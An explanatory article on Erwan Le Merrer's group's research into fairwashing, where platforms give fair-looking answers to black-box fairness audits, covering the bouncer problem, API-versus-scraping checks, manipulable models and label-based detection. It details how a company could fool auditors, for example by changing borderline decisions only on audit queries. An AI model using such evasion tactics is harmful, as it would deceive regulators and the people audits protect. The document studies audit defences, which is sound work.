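# Erwan Le Merrer on fairwashing and manipulated black-box fairness audits

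## Black-box fairness audits and the first results on deceiving them, 2019 to 2022

A fairness audit checks whether a company's decision-making software treats some groups of people worse than others. The auditor is usually from outside the company. For example, a regulator might send a few hundred invented loan applications to a lender to see whether its software treats women and men alike. If the lender can tell these applications from real ones, it can accept more of the invented women while continuing to refuse real ones. The lender then looks fair to the regulator, a deception that computer scientists call fairwashing.

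Erwan Le Merrer, a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria in Rennes, studies how outsiders can examine the algorithms of online platforms. His lecture *Algorithmic audits of AIs* (2024) covers field studies of whether Twitter hid some users' posts and what YouTube recommends, as well as proofs about what an auditor can learn from a system that may give false answers. He wrote the first of those proofs with Gilles Trédan, of the LAAS-CNRS laboratory in Toulouse. Jade Garcia Bourrée, at Inria and the University of Rennes, is first author of later papers on detecting manipulated answers. Benoît Rottembourg, at Inria in Paris, works on Regalia, an Inria project on auditing platforms.

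### How a black-box audit works

Researchers in this field call the audited company the platform, whether it lends money or shows videos. The auditor may be a regulator, a consulting firm or a group of users. In a black-box audit, the auditor sends inputs to the platform's system and studies the outputs without seeing its code or data.

The auditor first chooses the inputs, in this example realistic loan applications, each with a known value for the protected attribute, such as gender. She submits them either as a customer would or through an audit API, a programming interface that the platform provides for auditors. She then estimates a measure of fairness from the answers and judges whether it is within a given limit, allowing for sampling error.

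Two measures recur throughout the work. Disparate impact is the acceptance rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the advantaged group. The usual minimum is 0.8, a figure that goes back to American guidelines on hiring from 1978. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two acceptance rates, and zero counts as fair. With invented numbers for the lender:

| Applications from | Women accepted, of 100 | Men accepted, of 100 | Disparate impact | Demographic parity gap |
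|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 30 | 50 | 0.60 | 20 points |
| The regulator | 40 | 50 | 0.80 | 10 points |

The lender fails the 0.8 rule on its customers' applications and passes it on the regulator's, though a regulator who required a zero gap would still object. With 100 applications per group, the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points at 95% confidence. Using 1,000 per group would reduce that to about 4 points, but it would not remove the difference between the two rows.

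To get from the first row to the second, the lender turned ten of its 70 refusals of women into acceptances. It could have picked any ten, because both measures count who gets accepted and ignore whether the decision was right. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, call demographic parity the easiest measure to manipulate for this reason. Other measures compare error rates between groups, so a platform faking them would have to consider who really repays. The auditor would need to know that too, and nobody knows it for invented applicants, so the two simpler measures are more practical for her even though they are easier to fake.

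The trick requires the platform to recognise the auditor. An audit API identifies the auditor by design, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that regulators generally have to announce an audit beforehand. Rottembourg, describing Regalia in 2022, said a good black-box test needs queries that represent the system's real activity, cover enough of its behaviour, don't look fictitious to the platform, and are few enough not to disrupt it. These requirements conflict, since an auditor who covers more of the system's behaviour sends more queries and becomes easier to spot.

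### From misleading explanations to misleading answers

The word "fairwashing" first had a narrower use, which concerned explanations of a model's decisions. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defined it as "promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values". European data-protection law had begun to call for companies to explain automated decisions, without specifying what counts as a valid explanation. A company with an unfair model could therefore look for a second, simpler model, such as a short list of if-then rules, that mostly agrees with the first but scores better on fairness, and present it as the explanation.

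Their program LaundryML did this for two models, one that predicted income from census data and one that predicted reoffending. The models had demographic parity gaps of 13 and 17 points among the people who would receive the explanation. LaundryML found rule lists that closely matched the models' decisions but were considerably less unfair.

In that scenario, the company gives a false account of genuine decisions, whereas in the later papers from Le Merrer's group the auditor receives false decisions. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) credit Aïvodji and colleagues with the idea of a model that appears fair only during audits. That reads the 2019 paper a little loosely, because its company shows the auditor a flattering rule list but does not give special answers to her test cases. The 2019 definition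 covers both deceptions, but they call for different defences, because someone who still sees genuine decisions can compare them with the company's account.

### The bouncer problem

In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) asked how far such a comparison can go when a user receives explanations over the internet from a system she cannot inspect. The article was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020 as *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem*.

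Le Merrer and Trédan use the analogy of a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for the colour of their skin but blames their shoes, because the real reason is illegal. A rejected guest can check that her shoes are white and that she was refused entry, but not that everyone in white shoes is refused. Le Merrer and Trédan require a good explanation to work like a logical implication, so that if reason *a* explains decision *b*, everyone who meets *a* gets *b*. Such explanations would expose discrimination, but a user who has only one of them can verify only that *a* and *b* are true of her, not that *a* implies *b*.

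A single explanation therefore cannot prove that a platform ignored the protected features. Of all the possible rules that ignore those features, exactly half agree with the platform's decision about a given person, because reversing the answers of any rule that accepts the person produces one that refuses them. The platform can present any rule that agrees with its decision as its reason. Most would be absurd, such as "we refuse you and nobody else", so their number alone is little evidence of whether a user would be fooled. Le Merrer and Trédan therefore also showed that ordinary-sounding false reasons are available for decision trees, a simple type of model. In their example, a club that refuses disguised guests aged 60 and over tells one of them that it does not let in disguised people, but tells a younger disguised guest that it does.

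Comparing those two guests exposes the lie. Le Merrer and Trédan call them an incoherent pair, meaning two people who have the same legitimate features but differ in a protected one and get different decisions. A decision rule produces at least one such pair if it uses protected features and none if it ignores them. In principle, a tester could therefore detect any use of protected features by trying every combination of features, but this is not feasible in practice for a system with more than a handful of features.

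The definition refers only to decisions, and the search for pairs uses no explanations. Anti-discrimination associations already use this method when they send matched guests to a club door. The test does not depend on the bouncer giving reasons.

To find out how hard it is to detect discrimination from outside, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German Credit, a public dataset that rates 1,000 bank customers as good or bad risks on 24 features. They treated four of the features as discriminatory: employment, sex and personal status, age, and being a foreigner. For each network, they took 50 customers, replaced each one's values for these four features with those of every other customer in turn, and counted how often the rating changed. It changed in 4.25% of cases. Swapping a single feature changed it in between 0.27% (sex and personal status) and 2.27% (foreigner)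 of cases. Filling in one feature at random changed it more often, in 8.09% of cases, but produced odd profiles that a platform might notice.

From these rates one can work out how many pairs a tester needs before a clean result means much. If a discriminating system changes its answer on a share *p* of pairs, then *n* clean pairs in a row occur with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and for 99% confidence that has to drop below 0.01. At 4.25% this takes 107 pairs; at 0.27% it takes 1,704. (The article prints 160 and 2,555, which are the right numbers for 99.9% confidence, and it swaps the counts for employment and age.)

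That is a lot of applications for one rejected borrower, and a platform can block users who send too many, but a hundred pairs is not much for a regulator. The authors therefore limit their conclusion to the isolated user, and they concede that cleverer ways of searching may exist. Results also varied widely around the averages. The standard deviation on the four-feature test was 3.13 points, so some of the networks probably changed their ratings far less than 4.25% of the time, and 107 pairs would be too few for those networks.

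In the bouncer problem, heavier discrimination is easier to catch. Let *b* be the acceptance rate of the advantaged group and *r* the disparate impact. Suppose that anyone accepted from the disadvantaged group would also have been accepted as a member of the advantaged one. Then Le Merrer and Trédan's formula for the chance that a matched pair is incoherent reduces to *b*(1 − *r*), which is the demographic parity gap. For the lender above, this chance is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, so 21 pairs are enough for 99% confidence.

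This holds only if the women and men who apply are otherwise alike. A lender that ignores gender but relies on something correlated with it, such as occupation, can show a large gap without any incoherent pair. Le Merrer and Trédan leave such proxies out of their analysis.

Matched pairs also fail if the tester gets different decisions from everyone else. Le Merrer and Trédan raised this possibility themselves in *"Explainable AI" doesn't work for online services* (Kayser-Bril, 2019), an article for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch. They said that software can change its answers according to who is asking, so some of the checks should take place on the company's premises, just as food inspectors go into a restaurant's kitchen instead of judging it by its dishes.

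### Discrepancies at Meta and TikTok

The article also cites a precedent from another industry, in which Volkswagen and other carmakers programmed some cars to behave differently during pollution tests than on the road. The evidence for online platforms is much weaker. The two papers led by Garcia Bourrée cite three episodes, two at Meta and one at TikTok, as signs that the danger is real, but no account of these episodes establishes intent.

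The first concerns Social Science One, a project through which Facebook, now Meta, gave academics data on how people interacted with posts and links. Researchers had used the data for about two years when Alba's New York Times article *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that the data covered only about half of Facebook's American users, those who engaged with political pages enough to make their leanings clear. According to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*, a researcher named Giglietto had noticed that the data did not match figures on top posts that Facebook published in August 2021. Facebook blamed "a technical error", apologised and began to correct the data.

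The Independent reported that at least one of the researchers suspected sabotage. But Engadget pointed out that Facebook's own transparency report revealed the error, which is more consistent with carelessness than with a plan. This was also not a fairness audit that Facebook could have passed by leaving people out.

In their 2025 paper, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues say very little about the second episode, the study of Facebook's algorithm around the 2020 American election. Meta and independent scientists had jointly studied whether the recommendation algorithm polarises people, and critics later found that the algorithm had behaved differently during the study than before it. The paper includes no reply from Meta and no evidence about motive. It describes a change over time, which could distort a study badly. Fairwashing in the later sense requires that researchers and ordinary users see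 different things at the same moment, and the paper does not show that.

TikTok comes closest to the pattern, because its research interface and its public one gave different figures. Darius (2024), in *Researcher Data Access Under the DSA*, describes how a team collected the posts of roughly 400 European political parties around the 2024 European Parliament elections. The team used the research API, through which TikTok gives researchers data, as EU law now requires of very large platforms. The API reported far fewer views and shares than the app and the website showed for the same videos. It also counted comments and saves together and stopped listing an account's followers after about 3,000.

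TikTok promised a fix, and by July 2024 only marginal differences remained. Darius suspected that an outdated or incorrect database was the cause and did not allege intent. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues claim more than Darius found when they write of the Meta and TikTok discrepancies that "manipulation was detectable only when another source was available".

Complaints about the API continued after the repair. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Issues with the TikTok Research API and its effect on researchers* describes bug reports filed on October 21 that TikTok had not answered. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok was failing to give researchers adequate access to public data, according to Digital Policy Alert. *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)* (2026) still lists gaps in coverage and metadata among the known faults of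 platforms' research APIs. These complaints are about poor access and poor data, and don't amount to a charge of deception.

Darius's team noticed the fault only because some numbers looked wrong to people who checked them by hand. To confirm it, the team had to collect the public figures with a web scraper, a program that copies what a website displays. Darius adds that platforms have been making scraping harder.

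## When an auditor can verify an API and when she must trust it, 2022 to 2024

Darius's team could confirm that TikTok's research API gave wrong figures by comparing them with the correct ones on public pages. In *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits* (2023, revised 2025), Garcia Bourrée and colleagues asked when such a comparison can expose a platform that lies to its auditor.

The paper's auditor has two sources, the platform's audit API and data she scrapes from the pages users see. The API is convenient, but the platform knows who is querying it. Scraping is slower and gives her only what the platform displays. The paper assumes that the platform falsifies only its API answers, which is reasonable as long as the scraper looks like an ordinary visitor. A platform that recognised the scraper could also serve it false pages that matched the API answers.

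### The verification dilemma

The two sources rarely contain the same thing. A video platform's pages might show how often people watched a video, for instance, while the API gives what its creator earned. To compare them, the auditor needs a consistency proxy, a rule that predicts from the scraped data what the API should answer. (This has nothing to do with features such as occupation that act as proxies for gender.)

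With a poor proxy, the scraped data are compatible with any answers the API returns. An unfair platform could therefore give false answers that look fair, and its answers and public pages could match those of a fair platform that answers honestly. The auditor would see the same data from both, so any test that flags the unfair platform would also flag the fair one. More queries don't help, because the unfair platform can keep answering as the fair one would.

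With a perfect proxy, the scraped data fully determine the API's answer. If the pages showed both the views and the rate per view, the auditor could multiply them and check the reported earnings to the cent. But she could then measure fairness on her own figures and would not need the API.

So the auditor can fully verify an API only when she doesn't need it, and has to trust it otherwise. This is awkward for laws that oblige platforms to provide APIs for regulators, because an API is most useful where outsiders have no other view of the system, which is also where the platform can lie with the least risk of being caught.

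A proxy can be useful without being perfect, a possibility the dilemma leaves out. Catching a lie takes less information than carrying out the audit, since one contradiction shows that something is wrong, while a fairness measure needs an answer for everyone in the sample. Suppose a page shows 1,000 views and the auditor knows that the platform pays between $0.01 and $0.10 a view. The creator must have earned between $10 and $100. The auditor needs the API to learn the exact amount, but she knows that an answer of $500 is false. An intermediate proxy of this kind misses some lies. If the creator had earned $100 and the platform reported $10, the answer would still be in the possible range. Other proxies are right only most of the time, so a mismatch may be the proxy's error, a problem that the group took up in 2026.

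The API also remains useful because it saves time. Even an auditor with a perfect proxy may find it too slow to scrape everything, so she can take most of her answers from the API and check a few of them.

### A simulated audit of video creators

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated such an audit on an invented platform with 1,000 video creators. The platform pays a third of them $0.10 a view and the rest $0.01. Parity was 0.776, just below the required 0.8.

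That result is strange for a tenfold difference in pay, since the ratio of the two rates is 0.1. With only two rates, the parity measure is about 1 − *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of creators on the higher rate, so it doesn't depend on the size of the pay gap. If a third of creators are on the higher rate, the measure is 0.778, whether they earn a hundred times as much as the others or 1% more. Its lowest possible value is 0.75, when the platform favours half of its creators. If the platform had favoured only a quarter of them, it would have passed honestly with 0.81.

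The simulated platform can therefore pass by altering the API's answers for only 20% of the favoured creators, or one creator in 15 overall. If the auditor had instead compared the two groups' average rates and required a ratio of 0.8, the platform would have had to report the lower rate for about 97% of the favoured creators, or nearly a third of everyone. Nine random checks would then give the auditor a 96% chance of catching it.

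The auditor must divide her queries between measuring parity and checking the API against scraped data. According to *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits*, with about 200 queries she can measure parity with an error of 10% and still have a 0.96 chance of finding an inconsistency.

An error of 10% is about three times the distance between 0.776 and 0.8, so the auditor could not tell whether the platform was above or below 0.8 even if every answer were honest. If one answer in 15 is false, a 0.96 chance of catching a false answer requires full checks of about 47 creators. The paper's cost formula allows only one or two, which would find a false answer between 7% and 13% of the time. The 0.96 is better read as her chance if she could make many more checks than the formula allows.

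Smaller lies are even harder to find. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculated how many answers a platform must change to pass when its demographic parity gap is 0.01 over the limit. In an audit of 400 people, half from each group, it must change two. To have a 0.96 chance of finding at least one of them, the auditor would have to check 320 of the 400 answers against her second source, which would then give her most of the answers without the API.

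A platform so close to the limit arguably does little harm when the measure is the demographic parity gap. The same isn't true of the measure in the simulation, where a tenfold difference in pay is only 0.024 from passing.

### Whether an outsider may scrape, and what a court would make of it

The two-source method also has legal problems, since scraping may be illegal and a court may refuse the results. Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022) examined both in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, mainly under French civil procedure. Their account of European law is dated because the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act were still proposals when they wrote it.

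They divide audits into two forms, named after a policeman on his beat and a detective. A "Bobby" audit checks a precise rule. If a flight-search site claims to rank flights by price, one flight listed above a cheaper one disproves the claim. The bouncer problem's matched pairs also belong to this form. In a "Sherlock" audit, the auditor has no precise rule to check, so she collects many answers, uses them to train her own model to imitate the system, and studies that model, perhaps to find out whether the site favours a particular airline.

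With a perfect proxy, comparing an API with scraped data is a Bobby audit. The rule is that the two sources must agree, and a single disagreement breaks it. That should help in court, because anyone can check the disagreement by hand, and Le Merrer and colleagues think such a finding should carry as much weight as one originally made by hand. An imperfect proxy makes the audit closer to the Sherlock form, since the accusation then depends on a statistical inference. No court had yet decided how much weight to give such an inference. Le Merrer and colleagues compare it to DNA, which can be strong evidence in a paternity case but is often secondary in a criminal trial.

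Although Bobby audits are the simpler form, they carry more legal risk for the auditor because they use existing data, often about real people, which brings in data-protection law. In France, collecting personal data by fraudulent, unfair or unlawful means can lead to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. A Sherlock auditor can avoid much of this risk by inventing her inputs. Either kind of auditor may still breach a website's terms of service. YouTube's, for example, prohibit automated access except in specific situations. European copyright law has an exception for scientists who mine data, but only if their access was lawful.

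French civil courts generally refuse evidence obtained illegally or unfairly, but a judge can admit it if the breach was necessary to prove the claim and proportionate to what was at stake. An audit API could make it harder for an auditor who scrapes to show that the breach was necessary. The platform would say that she had a lawful way to get the data. She would answer that she could not detect the API's false answers by using the API alone. Her argument seems the stronger one if she scraped only enough to check the API, and weaker if she copied the whole site. She also can't count on protection as a whistleblower, because the EU's 2019 directive covers people who learn of wrongdoing through their work and leaves out external researchers.

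Most of these difficulties affect academics, journalists and volunteers. Regulators have legal powers to examine companies' algorithms and face few of the same risks. A discrepancy that would not convince a judge may still give a regulator reason to demand a closer look at the system.

### Models that can fit any answers

An auditor without a second source may still know what type of model the platform uses. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, proposed using this knowledge against a platform that answers the audit truthfully with one model and then replaces it. The new model has to repeat the old answers to the auditor's queries, in case she asks again, but it can answer other queries differently. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if every replacement that fits the recorded answers must have a demographic parity gap close to the auditor's estimate.

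A random sample does not guarantee this. In one of their examples, the auditor queries a random half of a group and estimates its acceptance rate accurately. The company then changes its decisions on the other half, which can move the gap by up to 50 points.

An auditor who knows the type of model may need far fewer queries. If a lender accepts everyone above a certain income, and there are 1,000 possible cut-offs, she can find the right one in ten queries by halving the range each time. The lender then can't move the cut-off without contradicting one of its answers. For the general case, Yan and Zhang described a procedure that always picks the best next query, but they proved that even approximating the number of queries it needs is computationally intractable. They therefore designed a more practical substitute, which they tested only on small datasets with linear models, which add up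 weighted features.

In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) showed that this advantage disappears when the model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, because the auditor then cannot use its decision about one applicant to predict its decision about the next. If she has queried shares *a* and *b* of the two groups, the gaps between them that the platform can still produce span a range of width 2 − (*a* + *b*).

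The range starts at 2 because the gap can be anything from −1, when the platform accepts all men and no women, to +1, when it accepts all women and no men. After the auditor has queried 10% of each group, the range is still 1.8, because the platform can accept all the remaining women and refuse all the remaining men, or do the reverse. She would have to query 90% of each group to reduce the range to 0.2.

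Only the number of queries to each group enters the formula. With 300 women and 700 men, 100 queries to women alone would reduce the range to 1.67, while 30 to women and 70 to men would reduce it to 1.8. But which women the auditor picks makes no difference, so a random draw does as well as any other strategy. The same applies to an auditor who doesn't know the type of model, since she cannot rule out any pattern of answers.

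A range of 1.8 is a worst case that no lender would want to reach, because it means accepting one group and refusing the other regardless of who repays. Godinot and colleagues tried to extend the proof to models that fit any moderate number of answers and generalise well from them, but their published bound is zero or negative when the auditor samples both groups at the same rate. It is therefore uninformative for that ordinary kind of audit, and the case for real models depends on their experiments.

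They used three datasets, which recorded whether 395 students passed an exam, whether 6,172 criminal defendants reoffended (COMPAS), and whether 22,268 people earned over $50,000. They trained linear models, small neural networks, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small trees, on each dataset, with 500 different settings in all. To measure flexibility, they tested how well each type of model could fit random labels. They then audited a random 10% of the data and calculated how far a replacement model could move the gap.

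More flexible models gave the platform more room to manipulate the audit. On the student and income data, the range reached almost 2, as the theorem predicts. It stayed much lower on the COMPAS data, where none of the models was very flexible by this measure. The settings that predicted best on new data were mostly easy to audit, with a range near zero, although the results were less clear on the small student dataset. An honest platform that only wants good predictions will therefore often choose a model that is hard to manipulate.

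A dishonest platform can choose a more flexible model and lose little accuracy. In most cases, the best model with the most manipulable settings trailed the best model overall by less than one percentage point. The exceptions were trees and linear models on the student data. Using the full range of manipulation afterwards would reduce accuracy much further, since a model that accepted only women would make far more mistakes. The more plausible danger is a lender that trains its model to give fair answers on the audited applications and accurate but unfair ones everywhere else. As Godinot and colleagues point out, such platforms "do not even have to lie to the auditor".

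Something similar may have happened in Japan. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to search its public Ad Library for scam advertisements. Meta then reportedly ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams it found, instead of filtering out scams systematically. The company thus cleaned up what the regulators were likely to see, although this was not a fairness audit and no model was swapped. If the report is right, the episode is better evidence of intent than the earlier ones at Meta and TikTok, and it shows that public pages are unreliable as a second source once the platform knows which ones the auditor will look at.

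Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far a company could still widen the gap after a limited audit. They count the decisions it could reverse to widen the gap, subtract the number of queries, and divide by the size of the larger group. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants of each gender and accepts 300 women and 500 men. It could widen the gap by reversing 800 decisions, refusing those 300 women and accepting the 500 men it had refused. Even if the auditor uses 200 queries on exactly these people, the lender could reverse the other 600 decisions and widen the gap from 20 points to 80. This again assumes a model that can fit anything. When they tried logistic regression, a simple linear method, on the COMPAS data, about 50 queries left the company very little room to change the gap.

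Godinot and colleagues concluded that regulators need either more than black-box access or certificates in which the platform proves that its model meets a standard. According to *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026), an auditor with the training data and code can discover that a company edited its model by hand, but she may still miss that it trained many models and submitted the most convenient one, because rerunning the code reproduces only the chosen model.

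## Using the auditor's private knowledge to detect manipulation, 2025

An auditor may know many of the right answers even if she knows nothing about the platform's model. A regulator with records of past loans, for example, knows which borrowers repaid. If she resubmits their applications and the lender accepts many women who defaulted, she may suspect that it chose its answers to pass the audit. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues developed a test based on this suspicion and asked how much unfairness a platform could still hide.

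### Fair answers and plausible answers

The auditor checks whether the platform's answers are fair, here defined as having a demographic parity gap of zero, and whether they could plausibly have come from a model in the auditor prior. This prior is the set of models she can reasonably expect to see given what she knows of the task. If no model in the set would have given these answers, she flags the platform as manipulative.

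Many kinds of knowledge can serve as a prior. Yan and Zhang's auditor, for example, knew the type of model the platform used. Scraped data can also serve, because they limit the plausible answers to those consistent with the public pages. The paper otherwise assumes the worst case for the auditor, in which the platform receives all her queries at once, recognises every one, and can adjust the whole set of answers before replying.

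The auditor's prior provably gives no protection against manipulation if the platform knows it. The platform already knows which sets of answers are fair, because the fairness measure is public. If it also knows the prior, it knows which sets are plausible to the auditor. As long as at least one set is both fair and plausible, the platform can send that set and pass the audit, however it treats its customers.

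Suppose the auditor has 200 old applications, half from women, and her records show that 40 of the women and 48 of the men repaid. She tolerates an error rate of up to 16%. A lender that knows her records can send them back as its decisions, changed only to accept eight women who defaulted. The gap between women's and men's acceptance rates is then zero and the error rate is 4%, and the lender hasn't had to use its real model.

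Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' theorem depends on the assumption that some fair set of answers is plausible. They assume this because otherwise the auditor could condemn the platform without asking it anything. Scraped pages are also public, but with a perfect consistency proxy the auditor can still use them to detect an unfair platform, because only the platform's true answers, which are unfair, match the pages. Public knowledge can therefore protect the auditor if it rules out every fair set of answers, but then she already knows that the platform is unfair, which is the verification dilemma again.

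### A private set of labelled cases

The paper proposes that the auditor keep a secret dataset of real cases labeled with the correct answers. She queries the platform on these cases and counts its errors. If the error rate is above her threshold, she judges the answers to be manipulated. The platform sees the cases but not her labels, so its best strategy is to start from its honest answers and change as few as possible until the fairness gap disappears.

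Whether the auditor catches the lender depends on which answers it changes. Suppose the lender would honestly accept 30 of the 100 women and 50 of the 100 men, and that 30 of the 200 decisions are wrong, an error rate of 15%. To close the gap, it must accept 20 more women. Of the 70 women it refused, 13 would have repaid. If it picks 20 of them at random, it corrects about four errors and makes about 16 new ones. This raises the error rate to 21%, which reveals the manipulation to the auditor.

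A lender with a good scoring model would instead pick the women it almost accepted. If half of those 20 would have repaid, the lender makes ten new errors and corrects ten old ones, so its error rate stays at 15% while it hides a 20-point gap.

### The ball and the plane

To calculate the chance of detection, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues treat the auditor's labels and any set of answers as points in a space with one coordinate per query. The plausible answers fill a ball of radius τ around the labels, and the fair answers form a plane at a distance δ from the labels. The platform's honest answers lie somewhere in the ball, and to look fair the platform moves them to the nearest point on the plane. The auditor detects this if that point is outside the ball.

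With two queries, the ball is a disc and the plane is a line crossing it. Answers from the middle of the disc move to the part of the line inside the disc. Answers from the far left or right, as seen along the direction of the move, land on the line outside the disc.

The authors then assume that the honest answers are equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. The chance of detection is the share of the ball from which a platform lands outside. Write *x* for δ/τ and *n* for the number of queries. Let *I* be the integral of sinⁿθ from 0 to arccos *x*, and *W* the same integral from 0 to π/2. The geometry gives

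*P* = 1 − [*I* + *x*(1 − *x*²)^((*n*−1)/2)] / *W*

The paper prints a minus sign where this formula has a plus. For two queries and *x* = 0.5, the printed version gives 1.16, which cannot be a probability. The plus sign gives 0.06, the share of the disc taken up by the two slivers at its sides. The appendix starts from the right volumes, but the sign goes wrong when a common factor is taken out. The mistake doesn't show in the two special cases the authors checked, *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, because the misprinted term is zero in both. Godinot, one of the paper's two first authors, repeats the formula with the minus sign in a draft doctoral thesis, *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*.

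The paper's minimum chance of detection, which is derived from this formula, is also wrong. In the two-query example the minimum is 0.55, but the true chance is 0.06. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues repeated the result on their conference poster, and Godinot uses it to advise that the labels should come closer to parity as the number of queries grows. The corrected formula implies the opposite, because the chance of detection rises with *x* for any number of queries.

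With two groups of equal size, *x* is half the gap in the labels divided by the square root of the tolerated error rate. The regulator above has a gap of 8 points in her labels and tolerates 16% errors, so *x* is 0.04/0.4, or 0.1. Her chance of detection is then about 0.20 with 100 queries, 0.43 with 200, 0.74 with 400 and 0.98 with 1,000. For numbers of this size, the chance depends almost entirely on *nx*², so an auditor whose labels have half the gap needs four times as many queries for the same chance of detection.

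### How far to trust the formula

These figures depend on the assumption that honest answers are spread evenly through the ball. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues argue that an auditor who does not know the true distribution must assume a uniform one. But in a ball with many dimensions, nearly all the volume lies just under the surface. With 100 queries, half the volume is in the outermost 0.7% of the radius. The formula therefore describes a platform that already makes almost as many errors as the auditor tolerates, so a few more are enough for the auditor to detect manipulation. A lender with an error rate of 12% and a threshold of 16% could add many more errors before being detected.

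Another simplification favours the platform, because the plane includes fractional answers, such as accepting someone by 0.6. The shortest way to close a 20-point gap among 200 applicants is to raise every woman's answer by 0.1 and lower every man's by 0.1, a distance of 1.4. A real lender has to say yes or no, so it would have to reverse 20 decisions, a distance of 4.5. Because the two simplifications have opposite effects, the formula is a poor guide to the real chance of detection.

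The paper also assumes that an honest platform is always plausible, which rules out false alarms by definition. In practice the auditor has only a sample, so an honest platform can fail by chance. A lender with a true error rate of 15%, tested on 200 labelled cases against a 16% threshold, will fail about a third of the time.

A more serious false alarm is possible when a lender really does accept women and men at the same rate. A lender that repaired its model for all its customers could send exactly the same answers as one that changed them only for the audit, and the auditor would have to treat both alike. When the labels differ between the groups, equal acceptance rates reduce accuracy, so the auditor may accuse a company of lying because it made its model fair. In the extreme case, where τ equals δ and the paper says detection is certain, no fair set of answers is plausible, and the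 auditor flags every fair platform, honest or not.

At the other extreme, the labels show no gap and the chance of detection is zero. The plane then passes through the centre of the ball, so moving the answers onto it never takes them further from the truth. Suppose women and men repay equally often, but the lender refuses women out of prejudice. Its false answers can then be more accurate than its real ones, so a test of accuracy won't catch the manipulation, even though this is the clearest case of discrimination.

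### Experiments with census records and photographs

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also simulated audits to measure concealable unfairness, the largest demographic parity gap a platform can hide before the auditor flags the platform as manipulative. One dataset came from 2018 census records for Minnesota. They trained gradient-boosted trees and logistic regression models on it to predict whether a person aged 16 to 90 had a job, and the two groups were people recorded as "white alone" and everyone else. The other dataset, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities with labels such as "smiling" or "high cheekbones". A small neural network predicted these labels, and the groups were men and women.

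To simulate manipulation, the authors adapted four published methods for making unfair models fairer. They point out that the best way to fool the audit is also the best way to repair the model, except that the platform applies it only to the auditor's cases. These methods hid gaps of 10 to 20 points, almost always enough to conceal all of the original model's unfairness. Honest models made errors on roughly 10% to 20% of cases, depending on the task, so a single suspicion threshold would not suit every audit.

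The authors therefore trained a set of models for each task and used the error rate of the most accurate one as the threshold. They then varied the number of labelled cases from 100 to 5,000. For "smiling", the amount of unfairness the platform could hide fell to zero as the number of cases grew. For "high cheekbones" and for both models of the census data, the platform could still hide some unfairness at 5,000 cases.

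The paper attributes the difference to noise in the labels. People mostly agree on what a smile is, so good models have similar error rates and the auditor can set a tight threshold. They agree less on whether someone has high cheekbones. Employment is hard to predict because two people of the same age and education can differ in whether they have a job. A platform can hide false answers among errors that even a good model would make, as the lender did with its borderline applicants. With more queries, the auditor can measure the error rate more precisely, but the labels are no easier to predict. This explanation is plausible, but Godinot calls it a hypothesis, while the paper states it as fact. With only one easy label, the experiment can't separate the effect of noise from that of other differences between the tasks.

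The results also cast doubt on the detection formula. With 5,000 queries, groups of equal size and a threshold of 20%, the formula gives a 98% chance of detection when the gap in the labels is 4 points. The labels in the three harder tests probably had larger gaps, since the models trained on them did. Yet the platform could still hide some unfairness in those tests.

The threshold in these experiments is also stricter than a regulator could use. If it equals the error rate of the best available model, an honest platform with a slightly worse model exceeds it, which contradicts the assumption that honest platforms are plausible. The experiments measure how much a manipulator can hide, but not how often an honest company would be flagged. To reduce false alarms, a regulator would have to raise the threshold, which would give manipulators more room to manipulate, perhaps even for "smiling".

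"Smiling" is also a weak example because its labels are hard to keep secret. Anyone at the platform can see who is smiling in the auditor's photographs. The platform could label the photographs by hand and then change only as many answers as parity requires. If the groups were of equal size and the labels had a gap of 15 points, it would have to falsify 7.5% of its answers, which would pass a threshold of 10%. The simulated platform started from its own model's answers and did not try this. The method needs labels that a good model can predict but the platform can't look up. Loan repayments may qualify if the regulator has records that the lender lacks, though such records are expensive to collect.

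### Changing the model after the audit

The auditor can use her labels to check only the answers she receives, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues acknowledge that a platform can change its model afterwards. The lender in the earlier example, with 1,000 applicants of each gender and a fully flexible model, could then widen its gap from 20 points to 80 despite an audit of 200 queries, according to the formula that Verma and colleagues published in August 2026.

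That figure assumes the auditor queries only accepted women and refused men, a sample useless for measuring fairness. Verma and colleagues therefore proved further bounds for an auditor whose sample must also show roughly the true gap.

If she samples equal numbers of women and men, and the two groups of applicants are the same size, the lender can widen the gap by at least

[*N* − (*B*/2)(1 + *t*)] / *s*

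Here *N* is the number of decisions worth reversing, *B* is the number of queries, *s* is the size of each group, and *t* is the true gap plus the allowed error. If the groups differ in size, the last step of the proof works only if the advantaged group is the larger one. For the lender, *N* is 800 and *s* is 1,000. With an allowed error of 5 points, *t* is 0.25, so 200 queries protect 125 decisions and the gap can grow to 87.5 points.

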